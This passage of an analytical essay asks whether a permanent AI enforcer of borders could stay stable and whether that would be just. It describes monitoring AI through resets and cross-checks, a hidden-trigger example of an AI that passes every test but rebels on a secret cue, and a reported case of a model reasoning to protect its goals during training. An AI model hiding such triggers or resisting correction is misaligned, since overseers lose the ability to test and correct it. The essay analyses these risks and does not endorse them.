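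The reply is persuasive about slavery and colonial rule, where opinion changed in many countries and the change has mostly lasted. It is less persuasive about the 1930s, when many people in Britain, France and Germany understood the faults of Versailles better than its drafters had, but Hitler decided what replaced it. Better judgement helps only when the people who have it can influence the outcome. They may not need a weak guarantor to have that influence, since the Britons who turned against the slave trade changed the policy of the strongest naval power of their time from within.

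## Could a superintelligent keeper avoid decline?

A keeper could probably escape most of the causes that weakened past guarantors. Whether it would keep enforcing the same rules is less clear, because its values might change as it learned. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues in detail that an AI enforcer could last. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person.

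They argue that with AGI, people could store detailed values without losing any information and build institutions of AI systems that faithfully pursued those values. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is.

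On their definition, an event locks in a feature of the world if the feature's long-run future was notably uncertain before the event and far fewer outcomes have a real chance after it. Human extinction would be one example. In the river valley, the port might end up held by either people, ruled jointly or in ruins. If a keeper took over the partition and only one of these outcomes remained likely, its arrival would have locked in the port's fate.

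The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in as the point at which key features of a civilisation become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his colleagues avoid this definition because it requires saying who cannot make the change. If a keeper could move the line through the valley at any moment, but its values meant it never would, the line would still count as locked in under their definition.

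### Storing values

Written laws don't capture everything their makers intended. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they would have thought of a technology they never imagined. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind instead, such as an AI that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the founders, and consult it when new questions arose.

A stored mind is a long string of digits, and an institution can protect digits by keeping several copies and trusting the majority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy of a binary digit has a 1 percent chance of flipping in a year, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two have flipped:

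3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion |

Each extra pair of copies cuts the risk by a factor of nearly 30. But the institution must also repair the copies that disagree with the majority. If it never did, after about seventy years most copies would probably have flipped at least once, and the majority would become unreliable. With yearly repairs, a digit stored in eleven copies has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of changing within a million years.

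Engineers have more efficient methods than plain copying. Under certain assumptions, a fixed proportion of extra storage can make the chance of an error in a long message as small as anyone likes. Computers can protect calculations similarly, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. At the rates in the table, a calculation a billion times longer would need only about thirteen more copies of each step. An earthquake or a meteor could destroy many copies at once, so the institution would also spread them around the world.

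### Keeping AI systems loyal

Error correction protects a record, but a system that acts on the record must keep learning about the world, and what it learns may change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently resetting systems to a state the institution has thoroughly tested, and having them check one another.

Suppose a year of learning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of shifting a system's values. A single system that never reset would have about a 63 percent chance of shifting within a thousand years. If five copies started afresh every year, learned independently and decided by majority vote, the chance of most of them shifting in any given year would be about 1 in 100 million. Over a million years, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 1 percent.

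Some work takes longer than the time between resets. An AI engineer might need years of experience, so copies with less experience would have to approve each of its designs. For an important decision, the institution could start several copies of the original system and give each the same arguments in a different order. Answers that depended on the order would be a warning sign. Supervisors might also inspect a system's internal computations for signs that its goals had changed.

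All this requires a way to give AI systems the intended goals. This is known as the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and his colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version, because it could ban competing AI and take as long as it needed. It could also make do with systems of roughly human ability.

A keeper is superintelligent by definition, so it would lose that last advantage. The proposed tests work best when the testers are at least as capable as the system they are testing. People would not be capable enough to test a keeper this way, and although copies of the keeper would be, their results could be trusted only if the original was trustworthy. Several weaker systems with more computing power might be able to check a slightly stronger one. An institution could perhaps repeat this in small steps until it reached a keeper, but each step would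 add a chance of error.

### Staying dominant

Past rulers needed soldiers, officials and workers, who might desert or rebel. An institution that already dominated the world could give those jobs to loyal AI systems, which it could produce in any number. It could also assign one to watch each person on Earth.

By estimates cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, Amazon charged about $10 an hour in 2022 for hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain. Renting that much for each of 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's output. But the price of computation has historically fallen at least sixfold every decade. At that pace, the cost would fall to about $3 trillion a year after three more decades, although current chips are approaching physical limits.

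Such close surveillance may not be necessary. A dominant institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons that could threaten it and from leaving for parts of space it did not control. It might also have to suppress ideas that could corrupt its own AI systems. The three researchers are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because one successful hack could do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

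Rival states might agree to create a keeper. A jointly designed AI with enough force to hold both sides to a deal could solve Powell's commitment problem.

### How long could it last?

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and dominance solid. They are less certain about alignment and drift, because they cannot show they have found every way values might change. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could choose to stop changing altogether.

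For periods of billions or trillions of years, they name three things that could end a dominant institution:

- an encounter with an alien civilisation of similar or greater power
- the exhaustion of usable resources, which the second law of thermodynamics makes inevitable
- a physical event that disrupted the whole universe, though standard cosmology predicts none

They consider aliens the most likely of these to upset a stable order, but models of alien expansion suggest that first contact is probably billions of years away. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are more confident that this deserves at least a 20 percent probability.

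Natural disasters should be a smaller problem for AI than for people. Ord put the natural risk of human extinction or permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that risk never changed, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because their dust would block sunlight and kill crops, but AI systems could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared.

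An institution that faces a constant risk of failure will eventually fail. With a 1 percent chance of failing in each decade, a keeper would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. But if it could halve the risk every decade, its chance of ever failing would be below 2 percent. Finnveden and his colleagues expect that an institution could improve in roughly this way, by making itself secure for a few decades and using that time to prepare for the next few centuries. It is harder to know whether the risk could keep falling, because a keeper can reduce only the dangers it knows about.

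### Succession and outside examples

States have been unstable for reasons that may not apply to AI. *AGI and Lock-in* lists four: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology that favours new values, and internal rebellion. For example, the Aztec empire had lasted about a century when the Spanish and their local allies conquered it, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread.

The economist Bryan Caplan put most weight on the first two. In a 2005 Econlib post previewing a book chapter on whether totalitarian rule could become permanent, he asked whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or had been unlucky. Nazi Germany lasted twelve years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's death.

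Caplan concluded that a totalitarian regime can last if it keeps finding successors who believe in it. But a totalitarian state with freer neighbours must let its future leaders learn about the outside world, or it will fall dangerously far behind. What they learn weakens their faith in the system. Caplan therefore feared any technology that would solve the problem of succession, and any movement towards world government, which would leave no outside examples. A single keeper could remove both the need for successors and the outside examples.

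Elsewhere on Econlib, he argued that revolutions select for bloodthirsty risk-takers who truly believe in their cause, so prospects are bleak until the founding generation dies. Rush wrote in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* that every personal dictatorship must eventually face a succession crisis, and that the prospect of one affects the dictator's rule long before it happens.

Anders Sandberg, who studied long-term risks at Oxford, reached a different conclusion about ageing, which he described in an interview, Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. He used databases of political leaders to estimate how much age adds to a ruler's chance of losing power. By his estimate, authoritarian leaders rule for about twelve years on average and would rule for only about four more without ageing. Relatively few die in bed, he said, because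 most lose power to ambitious people around them. Caplan, by contrast, thought there was an 80 percent chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had found a way to live for ever.

The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. An average gain of four years could mean that every dictator gained four years, or that one in a hundred gained four hundred and the rest gained none. Sandberg also measured how long individuals held power, while Caplan asked whether the next ruler would be milder. The difference matters because a coup may remove a dictator but leave the system in place.

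Dictators are also getting older. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup found that their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Medical advances or better methods of holding on to power may explain this.

If Sandberg is right, an enforcer gains little from immortality unless it can also trust those around it. A keeper would have no ambitious generals, but a great many AI systems would do its work, and its survival would depend more on their loyalty than on its not ageing.

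Caplan put the chance of perpetual totalitarianism within the next thousand years at 5 percent, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The organisation thought the risk was much lower, and a later version of the profile puts it below 1 percent, based on a highly simplified calculation. These figures are judgements about an event that has never happened, and a keeper that only enforced rules between communities need not be totalitarian.

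### Which causes would remain?

The table lists the four sources of instability, along with Gilpin's causes of decline and the inertia that Boswell described. The keeper is assumed to already dominate the communities whose rules it enforces.

| Cause | Would it still affect a keeper? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rising cost of protection | Probably not | Costs rise mainly because rivals grow stronger, and a keeper could stop them from arming |
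| Rising consumption | Only if people could demand more from it | A keeper would not depend on voters or courtiers |
| Slowing growth | Yes, but it might not matter | Relative decline requires somebody else to grow faster |
| Spread of techniques | Only if the keeper allowed it | It would have to restrict rival AI and some weapons |
| Complacency and inertia | Possibly | A rigid keeper could decay, though no rival would be ready to replace it |
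| Foreign intervention | Not on Earth | Aliens are the exception |
| Ageing and death | No | Copies could replace damaged systems |
| New technology that favours new values | Partly | It is unlikely to end the keeper's dominance, but could make old rules hard to apply |
| Internal rebellion | By people, probably not; by its own AI systems, possibly | It would no longer need human supporters, but its AI systems might change their goals |

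Most of the ways a keeper could avoid decline depend on its having no rival. Gilpin's leading states had to stay ahead of neighbours who could copy them, whereas a keeper could control what its neighbours were able to copy. The remaining dangers on Earth would come mostly from inside the keeper.

### Values that shift with learning

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality brings stable values. The philosopher William MacAskill had argued in a book that AI could preserve a ruling ideology for as long as civilisation lasts. Hanson replied in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review on his blog Overcoming Bias, that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal too, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not die either, he added, but it changes and "consistently rots". He sees good reasons to doubt that an AI would keep its values in a separate module that learning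 could not affect.

Finnveden and colleagues share some of this doubt. People seem to store their values in a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if AI systems do the same, new experience might occasionally change their values. This is why the proposal relies heavily on resets. Hanson's examples are weaker evidence against a system that resets, because nobody can restore a nation or firm to its original state or test many copies of it.

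Testing has limits, however. Suppose an AI system plans to rebel only when it sees the factors of a particular enormous number that nobody has factorised. The testers cannot show it those factors, so it will pass every test. Close supervision in unfamiliar situations might catch the rebellion, and inspecting the system's computations might reveal the plan beforehand, if anyone can interpret them well enough.

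A keeper might also surprise its makers without any drift. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as saying that people can infer little from how a mind was trained about what it will want in other conditions. No test could fully reproduce the experience of ruling the world, so the keeper's behaviour might change when it began to rule.

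Research on current models offers a little evidence on whether an AI might try to protect its own goals. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

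This settles very little about a keeper, because occasional reasoning in one model does not show that its efforts to keep its values work, or that they would work for centuries. A system can try to keep its values and fail, as people often do. If a keeper did succeed, its makers might be unable to correct a mistake they had made at the start.

### Errors shared by every copy

Majority voting protects against errors only if they are independent. *AGI and Lock-in* treats independence as a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger disruptions. Copies of one AI system share their training, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them. The same false argument might persuade every copy, and the same hack might work on each.

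Suppose that, besides the independent errors in the earlier table, a fault that affects every copy at once has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year. With eleven copies, the chance of a wrong majority is then about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 2.3 billion. A thousand copies would not reduce it further. Over ten thousand years, the chance of at least one such fault would be about 63 percent.

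A keeper could use systems with different designs, which would be less likely to fail together. But such systems might also understand its values differently, and Finnveden and his colleagues warn that small differences in interpretation could lead to conflict. They lean towards a central source that interprets the institution's goals for everyone else. The institution could avoid depending on a single interpreter by using several and settling their disagreements before acting, but this helps only if at least one of them notices a mistake.

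Shared errors are probably the most serious objection to the reliability figures, because every other safeguard involves one AI system checking another. A few testers that notice a problem could have the rest reset, but resetting them would also restore any fault that was in the original design.

### Rules that lose their meaning

Even perfectly stable values need interpreting. Suppose the keeper must guarantee the port to the smaller people. The river silts up, trade moves to an airport in the hills, and centuries later most members of both peoples live as digital minds with no use for ships. The stored rule is intact, but it no longer settles who should have what.

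The keeper could consult a stored mind from the founders' time. That mind would need to learn centuries of history, and what it was told might determine its answer. Finnveden and his colleagues ask how anyone could distinguish drift from a proper response to new facts, and conclude that the answer depends on the original goal. Some of the founders' concepts may also turn out to be confused. For example, a rule that protects "persons" may have no clear meaning if minds can merge or divide.

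An institution that feared such questions could refuse to consider them, stop philosophical inquiry, or halt technological progress so that nothing new arose. This may work, and it is one reason the three researchers are so confident about stability on Earth. But the keeper would then have to control far more than the border between two peoples.

If the keeper reinterpreted the rule and awarded the airport to the smaller people, it would revise the settlement without becoming any weaker. An enforcer that never declines could therefore still change the terms it enforces, for better or worse.

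### Rot and competition

In *Will World Government Rot?*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson observes that some kinds of system grow and innovate over time while others decay and die, and suggests that global governance may make decay more likely. Boswell's account of inertia suggests a similar risk. Without a competitor, a keeper's faults could accumulate for a long time before anyone could act on them.

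Rot would not necessarily free the communities under a keeper. A keeper that began a million times stronger than they were could lose 99 percent of its strength and still be ten thousand times stronger. Hanson later wrote in *Beware Competent World Govt* that he had missed the most worrying scenario, a world government that is competent but has bad values.

He also doubts that any one power would take over. He thinks MacAskill's argument depends on a single AI improving so quickly that it outstrips everyone else, which he considers unlikely. This objection bears more on whether a keeper would arise than on whether it would last, because a keeper is by definition already too strong to overpower.

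In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky answered an earlier critique from Hanson by arguing that technology could remove many sources of change, including death, natural disasters and a government's limited knowledge of what its people are doing. But he conceded that competition between societies was different, since advanced societies could still attack one another.

Karnofsky suggested three ways military competition might nevertheless end. The first society to develop advanced AI might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in science within months. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and commit themselves not to attack. Or settlements in space might prove much easier to defend than to conquer. He also pointed out that a changing society can choose to become permanent at any time, and may never get the chance to reverse that choice. He was far from confident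 in any of this and called it one of the less developed parts of his argument.

### Control across interstellar distances

Spreading through space would make a keeper harder to destroy but also harder to hold together. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so a colony there would wait over eight years for a reply from Earth. Across the Milky Way, a reply could take up to about 200,000 years. Distant parts of the keeper could not vote together on urgent decisions or reset one another in time to prevent a revolt.

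Finnveden and colleagues offer two solutions. An institution that wanted only to outlive the Earth could occupy a few neighbouring solar systems and accept delays of a few years. One that wanted to spread further could give every expedition the same stable values and a procedure for settling differences if two colonies later met.

The second solution requires extraordinary reliability. If a keeper founded a million colonies and each had a one in a million chance of drifting, the chance that at least one drifted would be about 63 percent. That colony could grow for thousands of years before the others learned of it, and could become the keeper's first real rival. If defence is much easier than attack, the others could not remove it, though it might take nothing from them. A keeper could avoid this danger by staying on Earth and preventing everyone else from leaving, at least until the ageing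 Sun made the planet uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years.

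## What would a permanent enforcer cost, and what would it protect?

Messenia and Poland became free when the powers that held them weakened, and an enforcer that never weakened would rule out that way of gaining freedom. It would also prevent the wars that often break out when an enforcer weakens. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends mostly on whether unjust settlements could still change while the enforcer stayed strong.

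### Pressure from rivals

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill argues that societies change partly because people, companies, countries and ideologies compete. A world government, or one country that dominated all the others, would not face this pressure. He worries most about a single dictator. Moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views in open debate, and a global dictator would never have to. MacAskill also thinks that people who win such power are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. A dictator might still reconsider or step down, so even a global dictatorship would not completely settle the future.

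In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. He listed what usually limits the damage when an ordinary state stagnates or ruins its economy. Rivals may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, foreign technology may reach it, and foreign success may inspire reform or revolution. None of these checks would work against a bad singleton, because there would be no other society to overtake it or set an example.

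A keeper that enforced only the rules between communities would leave several of these remedies in place. People could still copy a better-governed neighbour, and could move there if the rules allowed migration. Invasion would stop, along with any liberation that depended on it. But if the keeper's own rules were bad, nobody could point to another world that had done better without them. An essay from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, lists three dangers of world government, from the most likely and least serious to the least likely and most serious: less diversity and competition, no way to emigrate, and global despotism.

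There is some evidence that rivals push governments to reform. *Guns and Butter?* (Obinger and Schmitt 2011) found that competition between the Cold War blocs increased welfare spending, which fits Dudziak's argument about segregation. But rivalry with France mostly delayed British abolition. A government without rivals would therefore face fewer obstacles to reform but also have fewer reasons for it.

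Rulers have also made concessions because they needed their own people. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that industrial countries built welfare states to head off the threat of socialist revolution. If machines could do the work and the fighting, elites would depend less on everyone else and might undo those reforms. He presents this as unlikely but catastrophic. His essay opens with Edmund Burke's remark that a state which cannot change cannot preserve itself. That warning gives ordinary rulers a selfish reason to reform, which an enforcer that could preserve itself without changing would lack.

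### Death as a brake on values

MacAskill calls death a natural brake on the persistence of values and power structures. He imagines Stalin copying his own mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Without outside interference, the regime might have lasted indefinitely.

A dictator's death usually changes less at first than this example suggests. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime survived through the following year in 87 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent after other kinds of exit (*When dictators die, stability reigns*, 2016). They also reported on Good Authority, a political science website, that coups took place in 6 percent of the years in which a dictator died in office, compared with 32 percent for other exits. Coups and mass protests remained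 comparatively rare over five years.

Part of the contrast arises because a dictator has to be fairly secure to die in office, while many of the other exits were coups or revolutions, which are signs of an unstable regime. The figures also measure only whether a regime survived, not whether it became milder, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin. The study is therefore weak evidence against MacAskill, who is more concerned with how long values last than with how long a person or regime does.

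Even if a keeper never died, the people living under it might, and their grandchildren could come to see an old partition differently, as many people did with slavery and colonial rule. MacAskill recalls Max Planck's view that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If parents could choose their children's values, or people mostly created AI systems with values like their own, that source of change might also disappear. A keeper that faithfully obeyed public opinion would then be obeying opinion that hardly changed.

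### Kant's soulless despotism

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that, in theory, states should give up their lawless freedom for common laws, as individuals had done. They would then form a world republic that eventually included every nation. Because he believed states would not accept this, he proposed an alliance to prevent war, though he admitted that it would always be in danger of breaking down.

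In the First Supplement to *Perpetual Peace*, Kant argued that separate states, even with the constant risk of war, are better than a single power that has absorbed the rest. He thought that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", stifle what was good in people, and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a peace in which strong, separate peoples kept one another in balance through lively competition.

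Kant argued that a universal monarchy would threaten freedom and eventually decay. The decay may not apply to a permanent enforcer, since distance weakened the laws of an eighteenth-century monarchy but need not weaken a machine with copies everywhere, at least on Earth. If the enforcer is a despot, however, the danger is worse than the one Kant described, because his universal monarchy would at least have ended.

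The claim about freedom depends on what the keeper does. The keeper might resemble Kant's monarchy if it ran every community's affairs, or his world republic if it only enforced laws between them. Kant defined freedom under law as obeying only laws one could have consented to. A line that the larger group in the valley could reasonably reject would probably fail this test, even if the keeper enforced it peacefully.

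### What a singleton could prevent

Bostrom thinks a good singleton could solve problems that many independent powers could not. It could stop arms races, which are expensive even when they do not end in war, and prevent a race to settle space that would waste the resources there. It could also keep one state or small group from using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else or take most of the world's wealth.

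*The Future of Human Evolution* adds a less familiar danger, that communities that spend part of their income on art, friendship and play could lose out to those that spend everything on growth. In an invented example, two such communities start out equal, and the first grows by 2 percent a year and the second by 3 percent. After 500 years, the first has less than 1 percent of their combined output. It may still be richer than it was, but the second could seize its property, buy influence over its laws or claim every unowned resource first.

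Bostrom proposes taxing growth and subsidising the good life to stop unregulated competition from destroying what people value. A single state that tried this would fall behind states that did not, so the remedy requires a singleton, which would have no external competitors. It therefore depends on the absence of rivals, which MacAskill counts as a drawback. Bostrom's argument is strongest if unregulated competition would have this effect, and he says nobody knows whether it would.

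A keeper that only guarded borders would provide part of this protection. It could stop the faster-growing community from robbing the slower one, but not from taking unclaimed land unless its rules covered that too. Bostrom also warns that banning every new kind of person or community for safety would produce a "fossilized" world. He thinks a singleton could allow experiments because it could step in later if one became dangerous. It might even enforce only a few background conditions and be almost undetectable.

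### Stability as protection from worse stability

*AGI and Lock-in* gives another argument for permanence. If society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it can never leave, it will eventually enter one. If the risk of a permanent tyranny were 0.1 percent a year (an invented figure), the chance of one taking over within 3,000 years would be about 95 percent. So if people refuse to make anything permanent, someone with fewer scruples may eventually do it instead.

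Finnveden and his colleagues therefore suggest that preventing bad values from being locked in may require some stability. A society might permanently ban weapons that could destroy civilisation, for example, or protect some basic human rights. They also cite Toby Ord's suggestion to lock in a commitment to minimise lock-in.

This is a good argument for preventing permanent tyranny, but a much weaker one for preserving a particular border. A keeper could block every attempt to conquer the world regardless of which people held the port. It would also protect against a bad lock-in only if it were not one itself, and its makers would have to get that right the first time.

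### A model of correction

A simple model shows how the loss of decline might affect justice over time. All its numbers are invented. It uses three quantities:

- *a*, the yearly rate at which decline leads to a new settlement
- *r*, the chance that the new terms are just, whatever the old ones were
- *b*, the yearly rate at which peaceful correction turns an unjust settlement into a just one

Each year, a fraction *ar* + *b* of the unjust settlements become just, and a fraction *a*(1 − *r*) of the just ones become unjust. The share of just settlements settles where the two flows are equal:

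long-run just share = (*ar* + *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose *a* is 0.01, so that decline redraws each settlement about once a century, *b* is 0.0025 and *r* is 0.5. The long-run share of just settlements is then 60 percent. When 60 of 100 settlements are just, an average of 0.3 a year become unjust and 0.3 a year become just. An unjust settlement takes an average of 1/(*ar* + *b*), or about 133 years, to become just.

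An enforcer that never declined would reduce *a* to zero. The average wait would rise to 1/*b*, or 400 years, but no just settlement would be lost, so the share of just settlements would tend towards 100 percent. If *b* were also zero, the first settlement would last forever. The table starts with 30 just settlements out of 100 and includes a case in which peaceful correction slows to a fifth of its original rate.

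| Years from the start | Guarantors decline | Keeper, *b* = 0.0025 | Keeper, *b* = 0.0005 | Keeper, *b* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 51 | 45 | 33 | 30 |
| 200 | 58 | 58 | 37 | 30 |
| 400 | 60 | 74 | 43 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 94 | 58 | 30 |

Even if peaceful correction continues at its old rate, a world with a permanent enforcer is less just for the first 200 years. The later gains take about 350 years to make up for the extra years of injustice, and they go to different people from those who lived through those years.

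### What the model assumes

The model's answer depends heavily on *b*. A keeper might lower *b* by removing the rivals and the threat of revolt that used to encourage reform. But it might also raise *b* by preventing wars, which would make it safe to give up land of military value.

Peaceful correction can also turn just settlements into unjust ones. If it does so at a rate *e*, the long-run share of just settlements under a keeper is *b*/(*b* + *e*) instead of 100 percent. If *e* is 0.001, that share is 71 percent under a keeper and 56 percent with decline. If the loss of rivals also cuts *b* to 0.0005 under the keeper, its share drops to 33 percent, and decline does better even in the long run.

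If *b* and *e* are the same with or without a keeper, the keeper does better in the long run when *b*/(*b* + *e*) is greater than *r*, that is, when peaceful change produces a better mix of settlements than the struggles that follow a guarantor's decline. If *r* is one half, peaceful change only has to mend unjust settlements at a higher rate than it spoils just ones.

The model also leaves out deaths. With 100 settlements and *a* at 0.01, decline redraws about 100 settlements a century. If a quarter of these changes are violent and each violent one kills 20,000 people, decline kills half a million people a century. A quarter is close to the proportion that Diehl and Goertz found for territorial changes. After the first hundred years, the table shows six more unjust settlements under a keeper than under decline. It would be hard to justify so many deaths to end six unfair tariffs, but six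 systems like helotage might kill as many people as the wars and keep many more unfree.

Finally, the model treats each settlement separately, although one enforcer would uphold them all. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that peaceful correction continues under the enforcer and a 20 percent chance that it stops everywhere (*b* = 0). Ignoring errors, the expected long-run share of just settlements is 86 percent, compared with 60 percent with decline. But in the 20 percent case, all 70 original injustices last forever. Bostrom describes this kind of risk as putting all the eggs in one basket. Someone who cared most about avoiding the worst outcome might reject the enforcer despite its better average.

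### Permanent enforcers and permanent rules

An enforcer is permanent if it never loses the power to enforce, and a rule is permanent if its terms never change. In the model, a permanent enforcer sets *a* to zero, and permanent rules set *b* to zero as well. Either can outlast the other. Africa's colonial borders outlasted the empires that drew them, and Britain was still the strongest naval power when it stopped protecting the slave trade and began suppressing it.

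MacAskill describes an AI system that enforces a constitution indefinitely, with the system's original version kept to check later versions. He compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American Constitution means. The Constitution they helped write barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and required the return of people who escaped from slavery. An AI system that faithfully enforced those clauses as their drafters understood them would have been unjust.

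But the same document allowed amendments, and a faithful enforcer would have had to uphold those too. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests an institution that is stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Yet a formal right to amend does not guarantee that *b* is large. The amendment that abolished American slavery passed only after a civil war killed hundreds of thousands of people. If an enforcer had prevented the war and left the amendment rules unchanged, slavery might have lasted much longer.

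The distinction also has a limit, because a permanent keeper must stop anyone from building a rival, so at least one rule has to last as long as it does. If the communities later voted to dismiss it, it would have to either obey and stop being permanent or refuse and become their ruler. MacAskill notes that a world that at first committed only to a few minimal norms could be drawn step by step into a much fuller lock-in. A keeper might begin by banning conquest, then restrict weapons research, and later restrict other research that could lead to weapons.

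### Borders that were unfair from the start

A permanent enforcer would have to start with some set of borders, most likely the existing ones. MacAskill considers a similar problem in space. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first can hold them indefinitely. If the rule were that each system belongs to whoever claims it first, most would go to the groups that were strongest when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. Owners could later trade systems or give them away, but the initial allocation would still influence who ended up with them.

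Kant wrote in *Perpetual Peace* that nobody originally had more right than anyone else to a particular part of the earth. He also allowed, in a note, that a law could forbid a way of acquiring territory in future while letting people keep what they had already acquired that way. Peace may need some such rule to begin, since few borders would prove just if their origins were fully examined. Kant meant this permission for the transition from lawlessness to law. If a permanent enforcer treated it as lasting title, it would permanently reward conquest.

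In the valley, the keeper would reduce the larger people's chance of winning a war to zero. They would then lose 0.2 by fighting and gain nothing, so they would not fight even if they held no share of the port. The smaller people would be equally safe from attack. They could share the port without fearing that the next demand would be backed by an army, but they would no longer face any threat that made sharing it prudent. Gilpin and Carr doubted that the privileged give things up without such a threat. The larger people could offer to buy a share, but they would be paying for something they had a claim to, and the partition had left them poor.

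A permanent enforcer could forbid changing borders by force, or forbid changing them at all. A ban on force would have protected Czechoslovakia in 1938 while still letting both sides agree on a new border. It would also have stopped Epaminondas from freeing the Messenians, whom Sparta was unlikely to free by agreement. A ban on any change would protect the same people from conquest, but it would keep every unfair border in place even after both sides wanted to change it.

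A ban on force could also cause fighting before it took effect. If governments expected a keeper to take over on a known date and accept the borders in place that day, each would have reason to seize land beforehand, as European powers did in Africa before their rivals could shut them out. The borders the keeper guarded might then be less fair than the ones in place when people decided to build it.

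## Can revision be built in without the enforcer's decline?

Between the World Wars, lawyers and diplomats looked for ways to change unfair treaties before anyone fought over them, which they called peaceful change. *'Peaceful change' in International Relations* (Kristensen 2019) describes how some relied on political bargaining, some on legal institutions, and some on a stronger sense of community among states.

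### Carr and Article 19

A court can settle a dispute about what a treaty means, but it is much less useful when everyone agrees on the meaning and one side wants different terms. In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), Carr argued that disputes over new terms are more dangerous because they cause most wars and revolutions.

Some lawyers wanted an international tribunal that could revise treaties on grounds of fairness. Carr replied that no country lets an impartial court decide political questions such as whether to introduce conscription or nationalise the mines. Political decisions have to take into account how strong the parties are, which courts ignore. States also had no shared idea of fairness that judges could have applied to Danzig or the Panama Canal. A world parliament could change the law, but Carr thought it would need a world state behind it.

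Carr found a better model in industrial relations. British law suppressed nearly all trade unions until the 1820s. Workers then won the right to strike and gained better terms over several decades of strikes and negotiations. Employers gave way out of a sense of justice or a fear of something worse. Both sides came to prefer conciliation and arbitration, although workers kept the right to strike. Carr hoped that dissatisfied states might follow the same path, relying less on threats of force as negotiation began to work.

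He did not expect the threats to disappear. A leader who gives something up has to tell supporters that there was no choice. Lithuania, for example, cut all communications with Poland after Poland took Vilnius in 1920. It probably gained little from this, but no Lithuanian government could risk backing down until March 1938, when Poland mobilised an army and sent an ultimatum. The border reopened at once, and most observers were pleased.

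The League of Nations had tried to provide for revision without threats. Article 19 of its founding treaty, the Covenant, let the Assembly advise members to reconsider treaties that had become inapplicable and to consider conditions that might endanger peace. The advice was not binding, and the Assembly normally had to be unanimous to give it.

Bolivia tested the article first. It had lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879 and formally surrendered the territory in a 1904 treaty. In 1921 it asked the Assembly to revise the treaty. According to *League and Treaties*, a newspaper report from Geneva, Chile's delegates answered that the treaty had been carried out, so Article 19 did not apply. They also protested against using the League to recover lost territory. A committee of jurists then found that only the countries that had signed a treaty could change it, and Bolivia dropped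 its request. China invoked the article in 1929 against treaties that gave foreigners special privileges on its soil, and received little more than a resolution confirming that members could raise such matters. Bolivia still has no coast, and in 2018 the International Court of Justice ruled that Chile had no legal duty to negotiate about one.

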